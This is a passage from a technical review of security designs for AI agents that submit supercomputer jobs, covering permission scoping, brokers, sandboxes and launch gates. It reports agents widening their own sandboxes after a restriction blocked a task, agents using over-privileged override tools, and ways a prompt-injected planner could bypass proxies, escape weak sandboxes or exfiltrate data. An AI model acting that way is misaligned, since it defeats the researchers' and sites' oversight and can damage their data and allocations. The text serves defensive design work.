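| Notes only | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction only | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. A control note that gave each tool's typical response time did not reduce early use on any model, so the reduction must have come from the information about privilege. With neither remedy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used powerful tools in only 7.9 per cent of scenarios, but it completed 19.9 per cent of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then stopped to report the failure. On a cluster, that would leave the researcher with an unfinished job in the morning, which is often better than having an agent override a safeguard.

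Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not fix the problem. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, the over-privileged rate fell from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent in one and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent in the other. Training aimed at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 per cent, but that is still too high for a planner that has a tool that can delete a project's data.

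These are simulations with a few interchangeable tools, and agents on real clusters may use override tools more or less often. But real clusters do produce temporary errors, and the logs from Harvard's cluster showed agents widening their own sandboxes after a restriction blocked a task. If the broker never offers the planner an override tool, the planner can't use one, but a person will have to step in to complete some tasks.

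### Permissions for each task

Somebody still has to decide which tools to withhold. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe an agent that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The agent can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tested whether software could choose an agent's permissions from the task description. The agent receives a permission only if three checks allow it. The first is a fixed limit for the user's department. The second is a classifier, a small language model with 355 million parameters, that predicts which permissions the task needs. The third is a set of fixed rules that forbid certain combinations, such as reading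 a database and making web requests.

The tests used synthetic office tasks from an invented company with six departments. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on another 100. Each of the 15 possible permissions had a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, and the weights added up to 31. Compared with granting everything, the department limits alone removed 27.9 per cent of this weight. Adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4 per cent, but 23 per cent of the tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10 per cent of tasks without a permission they needed and reach a precision of at least 0.90, but no version met both conditions.

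The 84.4 per cent figure includes permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. On its own, the classifier granted an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which 0.53 was excess. The tasks therefore needed an average of at least 4.36, and Noyan's figures imply that a perfect classifier would remove at most about 86 per cent. Little excess authority remains to be removed, so the missing permissions are the larger problem.

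The rules on combinations added nothing while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they reduced the permissions of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent but blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. One rule removed web access from any agent allowed to read uploaded files. Every department had that permission, so 28 of the data analysts' 90 tasks lost web access, although none involved an uploaded file. A rule that applied only after the agent had used one half of a forbidden pair would in principle have spared 56 of the 57 tasks blocked across the company. Noyan did not test that version, but the figures suggest that restrictions should depend on what an agent has read rather than what it might read.

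The test included only honest tasks. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker could influence the task description, so it should see only the user's own words and run before the agent reads anything else. The request to submit the simulation that a report recommends shows that the agent needs to read one file and submit a job, but not how large the job should be, so the broker would still need a cap on job size.

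### What a remote planner can see

Even when its actions are limited, a planner that runs in the cloud can receive the researcher's raw files. *PlanTwin* gives the planner a description of the files instead.

A local program prepares the description in four steps. It identifies each file's type and role, removes names and secrets, replaces exact values with broad categories, and fits the result into a fixed form with no free text. The description might list an object as a restricted, medium-sized document that changed recently and contains tables and constraints. It also shows how the objects depend on one another. The planner receives this description and returns a list of operations, such as comparing two objects. A local gatekeeper checks each operation and runs it on the real files.

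Repeated questions could still reveal enough about a file to make it recognisable, so the gatekeeper keeps a disclosure budget for every object. Revealing an object's general type adds 0.5 points to its total, revealing its specific role adds 2, and revealing a link to another object adds 3. The gatekeeper refuses any disclosure that would take the total over the object's limit.

The evaluation used 60 synthetic tasks and scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its operations matched the expected ones. With Kimi K2.5 as the planner, the average score was 0.808, compared with 0.843 when the model saw the raw files. That is a loss of about 4 per cent, whereas the loss reported in the abstract for the full pipeline is less than 2.2 per cent. The difference between the two scores was not statistically significant, but a comparison of 58 tasks could easily miss a small effect. The score was 0.887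 when recognisable personal details and secrets were blanked out of the files, higher than with the raw files, which also suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little.

The choice of planner mattered more. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.689 with the same kind of description, and the best model small enough to run locally scored 0.567 with full access to the files. PlanTwin let none of the tasks' sensitive items reach the cloud, whereas blanking out details let 16.5 per cent through. The links between objects can still hint at what a project is about, and PlanTwin limits that leak but is not claimed to remove it.

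These scores measure the plan, not the finished work. In the materials request, a planner that saw only categories could arrange the screening, retries and final ranking. But it could not pick two hundred promising compounds from a table it had never seen, so a local program would have to make that scientific choice.

Hiding the files also makes it harder for instructions planted in them to influence the planner, because it receives none of their free text. A hostile file could still cause the local program to assign the wrong categories. PlanTwin cross-checks those categories with fixed rules and sends uncertain cases for review.

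## Keeping the planner apart from the supercomputer: Diamond Agent, OPAL and LARA-HPC

In Diamond Agent, OPAL and LARA-HPC, the planner runs outside the supercomputer and starts jobs there by sending requests through ordinary software instead of entering commands directly. The three systems differ in where that software runs and in how much of the researcher's authority a job has once it starts.

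### Agents on login nodes

The easiest place to run an agent is a login node, where the cluster's files and commands are at hand. But many people share that node, and computing centres differ in what they allow on it. TACC, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, requires users to run all AI-assisted work on compute nodes and charges the time to their allocation. Clemson University also bars assistants from its login nodes, according to *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto*. NERSC, the US Department of Energy centre that runs the Perlmutter supercomputer, lets an agent start on a login node and run small programs there, but not long or demanding ones. NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, also allows light use, and recommends that agents run heavy commands through a program that submits each one as a batch job and waits for it to finish.

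These limits mainly stop agents from slowing the node down for other users. They do not reduce an agent's authority, because it runs under the user's account on compute nodes too. They also suit short sessions better than the overnight materials request. At TACC, a planner that ran in a compute-node session all night would use up allocation while it waited. On a login node, it might repeatedly poll the scheduler to check whether the jobs had finished. CHTC, the Center for High Throughput Computing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tells users to prevent rapid polling and not to leave agents unattended for long.

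The strictest rules concern what the agent does, wherever it runs. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits an agent from submitting or changing a job unless the user has explicitly approved that action, and prohibits anyone from leaving an agent in unattended control of jobs or files. The university's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* adds that safeguards written only into a prompt do not count as human oversight. A planner that repaired failed simulations overnight would break these rules even if it ran on a laptop.

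Moving the agent to a laptop reduces the load on the login node but can weaken the cluster's protection. NERSC's *Getting started with Codex on Perlmutter* warns that an agent connecting to Perlmutter by SSH from the user's own machine appears there as the user and escapes the centre's safeguards for agents. NERSC therefore recommends running the agent process on Perlmutter while the user works in an app on the laptop. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, permits an agent on the user's own workstation, even one that stores SSH keys. It forbids users from giving an agent on a third party's system access to LUMI, including through a Model Context Protocol server that the user has started there.

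### From request to finished job in Diamond Agent

*Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts a service between the planner and several supercomputers. The planner runs on the user's machine or on an ordinary agent host. It uses a short list of typed operations to inspect the available systems, draft a resource request, submit tasks, move data, fetch results, and revise or cancel a plan. The service translates each operation into the account names, queues and scheduler commands of a particular site.

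The service uses Globus Compute to act on a cluster. Globus Compute runs functions on a remote machine through an endpoint the user has authorized. Three of the four clusters in the tests have that endpoint on a login node, so some software still runs there, although the planner does not.

A job passes through five steps:

1. The planner drafts a ResourceEnvelope, a form that gives a minimum and a maximum for GPUs, processors, memory, nodes and running time, along with requirements such as the type of processor. The minimum is what the task needs to run correctly, and the maximum is the most that should still speed it up usefully. The user can also write the form.
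2. Fixed rules in nine categories check the form against every site. They cover authorization, blocked queues, hardware, time limits and the credit left to spend, among other things. A draft by the model also gives its confidence and its reasons, but neither can override a rule.
3. The service chooses a site and a job size from the options that pass, submits the job, and returns an identifier for the task. The planner can then shut down.
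4. A program called the Task Orchestrator watches the job. Within set limits, it can retry a failed job, extend its running time or move a waiting job to another site, all without calling the model.
5. When the job ends, or when the orchestrator meets a problem that it cannot resolve, it records an event. An adapter then wakes the planner with a short summary, which includes the job's state, the location of the results and the actions that the planner may take next.

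Xie and colleagues call this event-driven continuation. The planner can exit or restart while the job runs because the service stores the original goal, the request and the history of attempts outside the model's context. The service may deliver an event more than once, so each event has a permanent identifier and the adapter discards duplicates. Otherwise, the planner might submit the next job twice after a single simulation finishes.

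In the materials request, the planner would be inactive for most of the night, when nothing could divert it. It would be exposed again when it resumed and read the output or error logs. The service sends only a summary and fetches large logs on request, so a planner with no failed job to repair would read less untrusted text.

### Choosing among three sites

The service's choice of site is a calculation that involves no model. For a task t, a candidate c combines a site s, a queue, an account and a job size. The feasible candidates are

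F(t) = { c : Rⱼ(E, c, X) = 1 for every rule j, and K(t, c) ≤ B(s, t) }

Here E is the ResourceEnvelope and X is the latest snapshot of the sites. Each rule Rⱼ returns 1 if the candidate passes. K is the predicted charge, and B is the credit at site s that the user allows this task to spend. From the feasible candidates, the service picks the one with the smallest estimated completion time,

C(t, c) = W(t, c) + T(t, c) + S(t, c)

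where W is the expected wait in the queue, T the running time and S the time needed to set up the software.

Suppose the battery researcher has accounts at three sites, all invented. Each would grant the task four GPUs and charge one credit per GPU-hour.

| | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Predicted charge K | 8 credits | 4 credits | 4 credits |
| Credit allowed B | 20 credits | 10 credits | 3 credits |
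| Wait W | 10 min | 150 min | 5 min |
| Running time T | 120 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Set-up S | 15 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| Completion time C | 145 min | 210 min | 65 min |
| Feasible | Yes | Yes | No |

West would finish first, but the task would use more credit than the researcher allows there. The spare credit at North does not help, because credit at one site cannot be used at another. The service therefore chooses North. It would still choose North if injected text had led the planner to conclude that the job must run at West, because no rule takes the planner's conclusions as an input.

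The planner can still influence the numbers, because the running time may come from the task's own description. If the service also based the predicted charge on that time, a planner that declared 40 minutes for West would lower the charge to about 2.7 credits and make the site feasible. The job could then run for the full hour and cost 4 credits. Basing the charge on the time limit at which the scheduler stops the job would prevent this underestimate.

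A second gap is that B applies to one task at a time, so a planner could use up the allocation by submitting many permitted tasks. Xie and colleagues plan to add limits on a workflow's total consumption.

### Credentials and decisions outside the model

Cluster credentials, Globus tokens, SSH keys and project secrets stay in the software that authorizes and runs the jobs. The service never puts them in the model's prompt, so injected text cannot make the model reveal them. The model also cannot grant itself access to a site, open a blocked queue, raise a task's credit or allow more retries. It can request a new plan that excludes certain systems, but the service makes the final choice. The model makes the scientific decisions, such as which experiment to run next and with which parameters.

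The planner can also supply the code, which removes much of the protection. Xie and colleagues state that the service does not sandbox user code, which runs with the user's permissions on the cluster. A job written by a hijacked planner could read the researcher's other projects and any key saved in the home directory, even though the planner never held a credential. The rules control the job's size and where it runs, but not what the program does. In the earlier calculation with invented losses, the planner could cause the simulation tier's loss of 160 units instead of its own 10.

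A site could keep more of the protection by accepting only known programs, as on Aurora, or by giving the planner's jobs a separate account. Either change could be made without altering Diamond Agent's existing operations, but accepting only known programs would take away much of the planner's freedom to write new methods.

Other platforms also limit spending more tightly than access. *Agentic Tools Part 1* (Zheng, 2026) presents Trinity, an Argonne platform separate from Bhattarai and Vu's design of the same name. Its agents submit jobs at three US Department of Energy facilities under their owner's tokens, with a budget the owner sets.

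Diamond Agent's fixed rules are still worth having, because a language model making the same decision can get it wrong. In *Hierarchical Server Architecture for Agentic Science*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) give each cluster a "secretary" agent. The user sends a request in ordinary language, and the secretary's language model inspects the cluster and decides whether the job fits. If the user selects that cluster, the agent also writes and submits the job. The agent's decision was correct in 87.71 per cent of 19,973 simulated negotiations. In 1,611 cases, it wrongly declared a cluster compatible, most often because it had missed the required software version.

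These figures show how often a model makes mistakes as the gatekeeper. They do not measure resistance to an attacker, because the requests were honest and Sochat and Milroy switched authentication off for the tests. The secretary had a harder task than Diamond Agent's rules, because it had to interpret free text and search for installed software. A system could combine the two by having a model fill in a form from the request and fixed rules decide whether to accept it.

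### What Diamond Agent's tests measured

Xie and colleagues ran Diamond Agent on four production supercomputers, Delta and DeltaAI in Illinois, Anvil in Indiana, and Vista in Texas. Over 27 hours, it collected 543 snapshots of their queues and free hardware. The data were about three minutes old on average. Monitoring the four machines used little computing, 416 seconds of processor time in total.

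To test the placement rule, Xie and colleagues submitted identical jobs to all the candidates within seconds of each other, over 19 rounds totaling 83 jobs. The jobs only slept for three or five minutes, so differences in completion time came almost entirely from the queues. For each policy, the added completion time is how much longer the selected copy took than the fastest copy in that round.

| Policy | Median added time | Mean completion time | Chose the fastest copy |
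|---|---|---|---|
| Always use Delta | 42 s | 1,422 s | 0% |
| Shortest feasible queue | 4 s | 738 s | 47% |
| Diamond Agent | 4 s | 817 s | 47% |

Diamond Agent cut the median added time from 42 seconds to 4, but joining the shortest feasible queue did equally well on that measure and had a lower mean. Diamond Agent's mean was higher because a few four-GPU jobs waited much longer than it had predicted. Its median completion time was shorter, at 196 seconds compared with 322 for the shortest queue. The comparison took about four hours, which is too short to establish which policy is better in general.

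In a separate test, the model drafted three ResourceEnvelopes, for data preparation, inference and training, and all three passed every rule without manual edits. For the training task, the model proposed one to four GPUs and the service chose four. The job took an average of 345 seconds from submission to completion, compared with 58 seconds on one GPU, because the wait for four GPUs was longer. The request was unwise but valid, so it passed the rules.

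Two coding agents tested event-driven continuation. Claude Code fine-tuned an image-segmentation model on Delta, and Codex ran a job on DeltaAI. After submitting their jobs, they were inactive for 37 and 84 minutes respectively, made no status calls, and resumed when the completion event arrived. Xie and colleagues calculated, without running a polling agent, that checking every five minutes would have taken 8 and 17 calls. They also note that a simple script could watch a job. Still, a planner that works this way does not need to run on a login node or query the scheduler, which were two of the centres' main complaints.

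Xie and colleagues submitted one impossible request, for at least 200 gigabytes of memory per GPU, and the rules rejected it at every site with an explanation. They also simulated the loss of an endpoint, and the service submitted a replacement job to Vista 34 seconds after detecting the fault. They did not test any attack, so their results don't show what a hijacked planner could achieve with permitted requests.

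### OPAL's agent on the Frontier login node

OPAL, the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories, keeps its conversational planner off the supercomputer but runs a second agent on it. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a conveyor carries plants past cameras around the clock. The Frontier supercomputer measures traits such as leaf area from the images, and biologists ask questions about the results in a chat window.

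The Co-Scientist agent answers the questions. It runs on a cloud platform managed with Kubernetes, software that keeps long-running services going on a group of machines. It calls language models through a gateway that holds the credentials and enforces the quota. Most of its answers come from a shared data store where Frontier's hourly analysis jobs publish their results. The agent needs no account, filesystem access or allocation on Frontier to read that store.

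When a question needs an analysis that has not yet run, the Co-Scientist agent works out a plan with the biologist and asks for confirmation. The plan then goes to the compute agent, which runs on a Frontier login node. This agent finds the relevant images and checks whether the segmentation masks, which mark the plant in each image, already exist. If they don't, it uses Parsl, the task manager that also ran the Aurora simulations, to start the image analysis on GPU nodes. Parsl packs many short analyses into a single batch job, so they wait in the queue only once.

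The agents run under Academy, which Kamatar, Pauloski and colleagues built to deploy agents across supercomputers, laboratories and data stores (*Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents*, 2025). An Academy agent keeps its own state and works with others by exchanging messages. In OPAL, the messages pass through a service at Oak Ridge that requires a token. Both agents open outgoing connections to this service, so neither side has to accept incoming ones. The platform and Frontier are separate compute domains, and Rosendo and colleagues point out that no single controlling program can span both.

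The login-node agent still has considerable authority. It has to read images and write results on Frontier's shared filesystem, download the analysis model and use the project's allocation through Parsl. Like any process on a login node, it can also do anything else its account permits. If an attacker took it over, the separation from the chat agent would no longer help. An account that could reach only OPAL's data and run only OPAL's analysis would limit the damage.

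An attacker who took over only the Co-Scientist agent would be in a weaker position. That agent could send plans to Frontier, and in one recorded run a plan consisted of an experiment number, an image type, a rule for selecting plants and a formula for ranking them. Such a plan could waste computing time or produce a misleading ranking, but it could not run arbitrary code as long as the compute agent accepts only those fields and treats the formula as arithmetic. OPAL can have a narrower interface than Diamond Agent because it does one kind of analysis.

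The biologist's confirmation adds less protection against such an attacker. It catches misunderstandings before they use Frontier's time, but the Co-Scientist agent requests it, so a compromised agent could claim an approval that nobody gave. To prevent this, the compute agent would have to check the approval independently, for example through a signed confirmation from the chat interface. Services on the cloud platform can also reach the data store, the gateway and the model catalogue without separate credentials for each, so a compromise of one may expose the others.

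The design did not make the system slow. In a 40-day study of 360 plants, questions answered from the shared store took 3 to 10 seconds. A plan took less than a minute if the masks already existed and about five minutes if Frontier had to analyse eight plants first. The same analysis took between 30 minutes and two hours when the queue was busy. The batch queue therefore caused far more delay than the messages between the agents. Recording the agents' decisions, model calls, generated code and jobs on both sides added less than 1 per cent to the running time. Rosendo and colleagues report no security test.

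### LARA-HPC's job templates and dry run

LARA-HPC, a system for simulating atoms and molecules, checks the content of a job before it reaches the cluster. In *LARA-HPC*, Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should not handle login shells, schedulers or file paths directly. Their controlled execution layer is remotemanager, a Python package on the user's workstation. It turns an ordinary Python function into a batch job, copies the files, submits the job, waits, and brings back the results and error messages.

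A person first writes a job template for the cluster. The template for Fugaku, a supercomputer in Japan, fixes the queue, the project, the software environment and a two-hour time limit. It leaves open the number of nodes and two settings for parallel work. The simplest version of the system offers the model one tool for each kind of calculation. For a water molecule, the model could set the calculation's grid spacing, those three resource settings and whether to do a trial run. It would have no other access to the cluster. The template sets no maximum number of nodes, so any cap would have to come from the queue or a further check.

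Dawson and colleagues found such tools too rigid for research. To calculate the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms, a chemist may have to change the approximations, compare different spin states or repeat the run on a finer grid. Each variant would need a new tool. LARA-HPC therefore lets the model write the workflow as code, which must pass three checks. The first covers syntax, and the second covers whether the code uses the simulation software's functions correctly. The third is a dry run, in which the simulation program BigDFT reads the input, sets up the calculation and estimates the memory but skips the part that takes the most computing. If a check fails, LARA-HPC returns the error to the model, which corrects the code and tries again.

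In one published example, the model called a nonexistent function to find the centre of a water molecule. The dry run reported the error, and the model looked up the right function in the documentation. In another, the code specified a spin that a hydrogen atom cannot have, because the atom has only one electron. The code was valid Python, so only BigDFT's physics checks could reveal the problem.

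The largest example was a water molecule on a titanium dioxide surface, with 291 atoms. The dry run estimated that memory use would peak at about 197 gigabytes if one process did all the work. The user planned to run four processes per node on Fugaku, which limited each process to 6,656 megabytes. Each process would have needed 6,935 megabytes on eight nodes, which is over the limit, but only 5,473 on ten, so the agent recommended ten. Without this check, the user might have waited in the queue only for the job to run out of memory.

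Dawson and colleagues present these as illustrations and do not measure how many bad jobs the checks catch or miss. The checks also depend on the simulation program, because vague error messages would be of little help to the model. A planned fourth stage, in which another model would review whether the workflow answers the scientific question, was not yet complete.

### Mistaken jobs and malicious jobs

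A dry run catches a mistaken job because the mistake conflicts with something BigDFT can check, such as the number of electrons or the memory on a node. A malicious job can pass all of these checks. For example, a script could set up a water simulation with correct syntax, sound physics and enough memory, and also copy files from an unrelated project.

The dry run also has to execute the code it checks. It replaces BigDFT's main calculation but runs the Python around it, which is how the missing function was found. In LARA-HPC, the dry run takes place on the researcher's workstation, from which remotemanager also connects to the cluster. Harmful code could therefore take effect during the check, before any job reached the supercomputer.

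Unlike the OpenSSH monitor, remotemanager does not enforce a boundary against generated code. It runs under the researcher's account and has the researcher's permissions on the cluster. It keeps a well-behaved model to the approved route, but generated code running under the same account could bypass it.

The simple version with fixed tools is safer in this respect, because the model chooses values and writes no code. A laboratory with a routine calculation could use that version and still do a dry run to catch bad settings. When the model writes the workflow, the dry run should happen in a sandbox that cannot reach the researcher's keys or other projects, and the production job needs similar limits on the cluster. Dawson and colleagues call a sandboxed environment a critical requirement for future systems, though mainly for reasons of traceability, licensing and confidential data.

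## Filtering an agent's access to the job scheduler: agent_sandbox and Enclawed

A planner that repairs failed simulations overnight has to submit jobs while nobody is watching. *Best Practices & Limitations*, guidance from Purdue University's Rosen Center for Advanced Computing (RCAC), tells users not to allow this and warns that an agent that keeps resubmitting a failing GPU job can use up an allocation in hours. Purdue's containers do not isolate an agent from the user's files, so putting the agent in one does not make it safe to leave alone.

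agent_sandbox and Enclawed both place software between the agent and the scheduler to make such submissions safer. agent_sandbox accepts almost any program but keeps the resulting job inside a sandbox. Enclawed can restrict agents to programs that the site has approved and cap the computing time they use in total.

### Containers built for compatibility

Clusters use containers mainly so that a program and its libraries run the same way on different machines. Apptainer is a common choice because it does not require administrator rights. Purdue has configured Apptainer to give every container write access to the user's home directory, scratch space and, on some clusters, project storage. A simulation needs this access to read its input and save its results. However, an agent's mistaken delete command removes the same files inside the container as it would outside. Purdue RCAC considers this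 more likely than an agent breaking out of the container.

A security boundary has to start from least privilege instead. According to agent-sandbox's *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers*, agent_sandbox denies access by default, whereas an Apptainer container allows it unless someone restricts it. Apptainer can still serve as a security boundary if the user changes the defaults. Purdue RCAC advises people who need stronger isolation to turn off automatic file access. OpenHands' *Apptainer Sandbox* describes a toolkit that runs agents in Apptainer containers on clusters.

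*Using coding agents on Alps*, from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), gives an example of a tighter set-up. The agent runs in a container on a compute node. It can read one project directory and can write only to one output directory and its own settings. The node does not have Slurm, so the agent cannot start more jobs.

That also rules out the overnight materials request. Once an agent can reach Slurm, its container or sandbox no longer covers everything it does, because a sandbox limits the processes that start inside it and Slurm starts each job as a new process on another machine. CSCS warns that such a job has full access to the user's account. It points to two early-stage projects that extend the sandbox to the compute node: husk, which supports only Claude Code, and agent_sandbox, which supports several agents.

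### An sbatch command in agent_sandbox

Suppose the materials agent has corrected an input file and enters `sbatch --nodes=4 --time=02:00:00 relax.sh`, which asks Slurm to run a script on four nodes for up to two hours. agent-sandbox's *Chaperon* describes the route the command takes. (The project's documentation spells its name with a hyphen.)

1. The agent's shell finds a stand-in program that is also named `sbatch`. The stand-in collects the options, the working directory and the text of the script, and passes them out of the sandbox through a named pipe, a channel between two processes on the same machine.
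2. A proxy called the chaperon reads the request outside the sandbox. It can use munge, the service that proves a user's identity to Slurm. The sandbox hides munge, the real Slurm programs and Slurm's configuration from the agent.
3. The proxy compares every option with a list of about 40 that it allows. It rejects options that would run the job as another user or start extra scripts outside the sandbox, along with any option missing from the list. It also checks that the working directory really lies within the project.
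4. The proxy writes a new job script that starts `relax.sh` inside the sandbox on the compute node. It submits this new script with the real `sbatch`.
5. The stand-in prints Slurm's reply, so the agent sees an ordinary job number.

The proxy is a broker, like the monitor in OpenSSH, but it accepts a much wider range of requests because `relax.sh` may contain any program. Most of the protection therefore comes from the fourth step. Diamond Agent runs submitted code with the user's full permissions, whereas a job from agent_sandbox can write only to its own project and the agent's settings. A hijacked planner could still ruin the battery project, but its jobs could not overwrite the researcher's unrelated data.

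The stand-in alone would not protect anything. In an earlier version of agent_sandbox, similar wrappers checked each command, but munge remained available inside the sandbox. The project now calls that arrangement "a speed bump, not a wall", because a program could submit jobs without using the wrappers.

Other Slurm commands also go through the proxy. It records each job's session and project in Slurm's comment field rather than in the job name, because existing workflows often depend on job names. By default, the agent can list and cancel only jobs that sandboxes submitted for the same project. The proxy refuses recurring jobs, which would start without the sandbox, and interactive sessions, which it cannot relay. Parallel programs still work, because a job already in the sandbox can start its own processes across its nodes.

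None of the proxy's documented checks counts total computing time, so every resubmission in a retry loop would pass. A site can add limits in Slurm itself. The example in agent-sandbox's *Admin Hardening Options* allows each agent at most 10 running jobs, 20 submitted jobs, 64 processor cores and 2 GPUs. These limits slow the loss of computing time, but an agent that held two GPUs around the clock would still use 48 GPU-hours a day.

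The proxy also covers only Slurm's own commands. CSCS notes that neither husk nor agent_sandbox protects jobs that arrive through FirecREST, a web interface that lets outside software submit work to a cluster. A planner that runs outside the cluster and submits jobs through FirecREST would bypass both.

### Isolation backends and an open network

agent_sandbox can enforce its limits with any of three backends, which are existing Linux security tools or features. The project has conducted its own security audits of all three. agent-sandbox's *Security Policy* rates how well each enforces the documented protections, from "hard" to "none".

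| | Bubblewrap | Firejail | Landlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to other projects | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The user's other processes | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| The sandbox's own scripts | Read-only | Read-only | Unprotected |
| Keeping submitted jobs in the sandbox | Hard | Hard | None |
| Needed to run it | Permission for ordinary users to create isolated views of the system | A program installed with administrator rights | Linux 5.13 or later |

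With Landlock, an agent can bypass the proxy and submit jobs that run outside the sandbox. On some systems, it can also escape the sandbox on the login node. agent_sandbox tries Bubblewrap first, then Firejail, then Landlock. Ubuntu 24.04 blocks Bubblewrap unless an administrator permits it, so a user there may get Landlock without having chosen it. The files would appear to be protected as usual, but the agent could bypass the proxy. A site that depends on the proxy to restrict jobs should set the backend explicitly.

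The project counts 18 published vulnerabilities in Firejail, including 12 that let a local user gain administrator rights. Installing it on every node to contain agents could therefore expose the cluster to attacks by other users.

The developers assigned the ratings themselves. According to the documentation, nobody has formally audited the proxy, no security professional has formally reviewed the hardening advice, and the sandbox is a best-effort measure.

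Some stricter protections would break software that clusters depend on, so agent_sandbox leaves them out. It allows programs to run code that exists only in memory, because CUDA, PyTorch and JAX would otherwise fail. It also lets users change which libraries a program loads, as Conda and Intel's maths library require. Each sandbox gets a private temporary directory by default, but this interferes with communication between processes in some parallel jobs, so users who run those jobs have to turn it off.

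The network also remains open by default because, according to agent-sandbox's *Architecture*, Claude Code has to contact Anthropic's servers, and Slurm and shared filesystems need network connections too. A hijacked agent could therefore send anything it can read to an outside address, including the project's unpublished results but not the researcher's keys or other hidden files. Version 0.10.1 added an optional filter that blocks internal addresses but allows ordinary web traffic, so an agent could still upload data to a permitted website.

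Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California chose a stricter default for Blackhole, its sandbox for coding agents. Agents in Blackhole can reach only the laboratory's model services unless security staff approve another address. Before the agent starts, users have to download the code and packages they expect to need. The materials agent could work under that rule if all its software was already on the cluster, but it couldn't look up an unfamiliar error online.

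Users can also start an agent outside agent_sandbox, so a site that wants a firm boundary needs a control that users cannot skip. The project's hardening guide suggests a second account for each person's agent, such as `alice_ai` for `alice`. File permissions would then keep the agent away from Alice's keys even without a sandbox. The scheduler's records would also separate the agent's jobs from hers, which the shared accounts on Harvard's cluster did not do. The guide rates this as a high-effort change because administrators must create accounts, groups and file permissions for every user.

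### The same command at Enclawed's launch gate

agent_sandbox changes the job so that it runs in a sandbox. Enclawed leaves the command unchanged and decides only whether to let it run. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, describes the system. Metere works for Enclawed, Inc., the company that makes it, and no independent group's results are available for comparison.

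The launch gate is part of the tool the agent uses to run commands. When the agent enters the `sbatch` command, the gate splits the line into words and reads `relax.sh`. It combines the options in the script with those on the command line and searches the script for further launches. From this it works out which program will run, with how many processes, on how many nodes, for how long and under which account.

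It then compares the launch with the site's policy, which can list approved programs, accounts and queues, and cap the number of processes, the number of nodes and the running time. If `relax.sh` starts LAMMPS, a widely used molecular simulation program, and the policy approves it at that size, the gate allows the command. Otherwise it refuses and gives a reason. As in Bhattarai and Vu's Command Gate, no language model takes part in the decision. The gate applies the same rules when an agent on a laptop sends `sbatch` to the cluster over SSH.

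The gate also refuses any launch it cannot fully parse. If the agent had written `--nodes=$N`, the gate would have refused, because it could not determine what value `N` would have when the shell ran the command. The agent could then have tried again with the number written out. The gate also refuses commands that contain unknown options or unclosed quotation marks, or that try to change which program or library a name refers to. Some of these commands will be harmless, so a site can first run the gate in a mode that records its decisions without blocking anything, and count the false refusals.

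This rule helps only when the gate fails to parse a command. During development, the gate parsed one request for 64 processes as a request for two. Metere's tests caught the error, but in use such a mistake could have let an oversized job through. The parser is therefore part of the security boundary, and supporting each scheduler's syntax adds more code that has to be correct.

The site has to install each approved program where the agent's account cannot alter it, or the agent could replace the program and keep the approved name. If an agent writes a new workflow, as in LARA-HPC, someone would need to approve the workflow before it runs. agent_sandbox suits new code better because it confines whatever the script contains. An approved program under Enclawed also runs with the account's ordinary file access, so a harmful input file could do more damage there than in agent_sandbox.

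The gate checks only commands that pass through the agent's command tool. Enclawed relies on separate controls for other routes to the scheduler. When it runs on Bubblewrap or Firejail, agent_sandbox instead hides the credentials those routes would require.

### A budget of 100 node-hours

Enclawed's policy can include a lifetime budget in node-hours, where one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. The gate keeps a ledger and charges each job when it admits it. If job *i* asks for *nᵢ* nodes and *tᵢ* hours, the gate admits job *k* only if

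n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + … + nₖtₖ ≤ H

where H is the budget and the sum covers the jobs already admitted as well as the new one.

Suppose the researcher sets H at 100 node-hours for the night. Each job requests four nodes for two hours, or 4 × 2 = 8 node-hours. Twelve jobs total 96 node-hours. A thirteenth would raise the total to 104, so the gate refuses it. The remaining four node-hours are enough for a job on four nodes for one hour.

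A running total limits combined use across tasks, which Diamond Agent's separate limit on each task does not. Counting jobs against the total in advance also stops a planner from submitting a large number of them before the first one finishes.

The method can overcharge jobs that fail early. Suppose each job in a retry loop crashes after five minutes, having used a third of a node-hour, but the ledger records eight. If the ledger keeps that charge, the gate ends the loop after 12 attempts, which have used about 4 node-hours. If it charged only for actual use, the loop could make 300 attempts over 25 hours. The researcher may prefer the early stop, since most of the allocation would still be there in the morning. But a few unlucky crashes could also block useful jobs for the rest of the night.

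Metere says the gate's decision depends only on the policy and the text of the command. The budget is an exception, because the gate allows the twelfth command but refuses the thirteenth, even if the two are identical. An auditor would also need the ledger to reproduce that refusal.

### Leases and supervisors

The gate's work ends once the scheduler accepts the job. Enclawed's other main parts, the leases and supervisors, act while the job is running.

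A parallel simulation consists of many processes that exchange data, usually through a standard called MPI (Message Passing Interface). Enclawed puts its own launcher in front of the normal one. For each process, this launcher starts a supervisor, which then starts the process.

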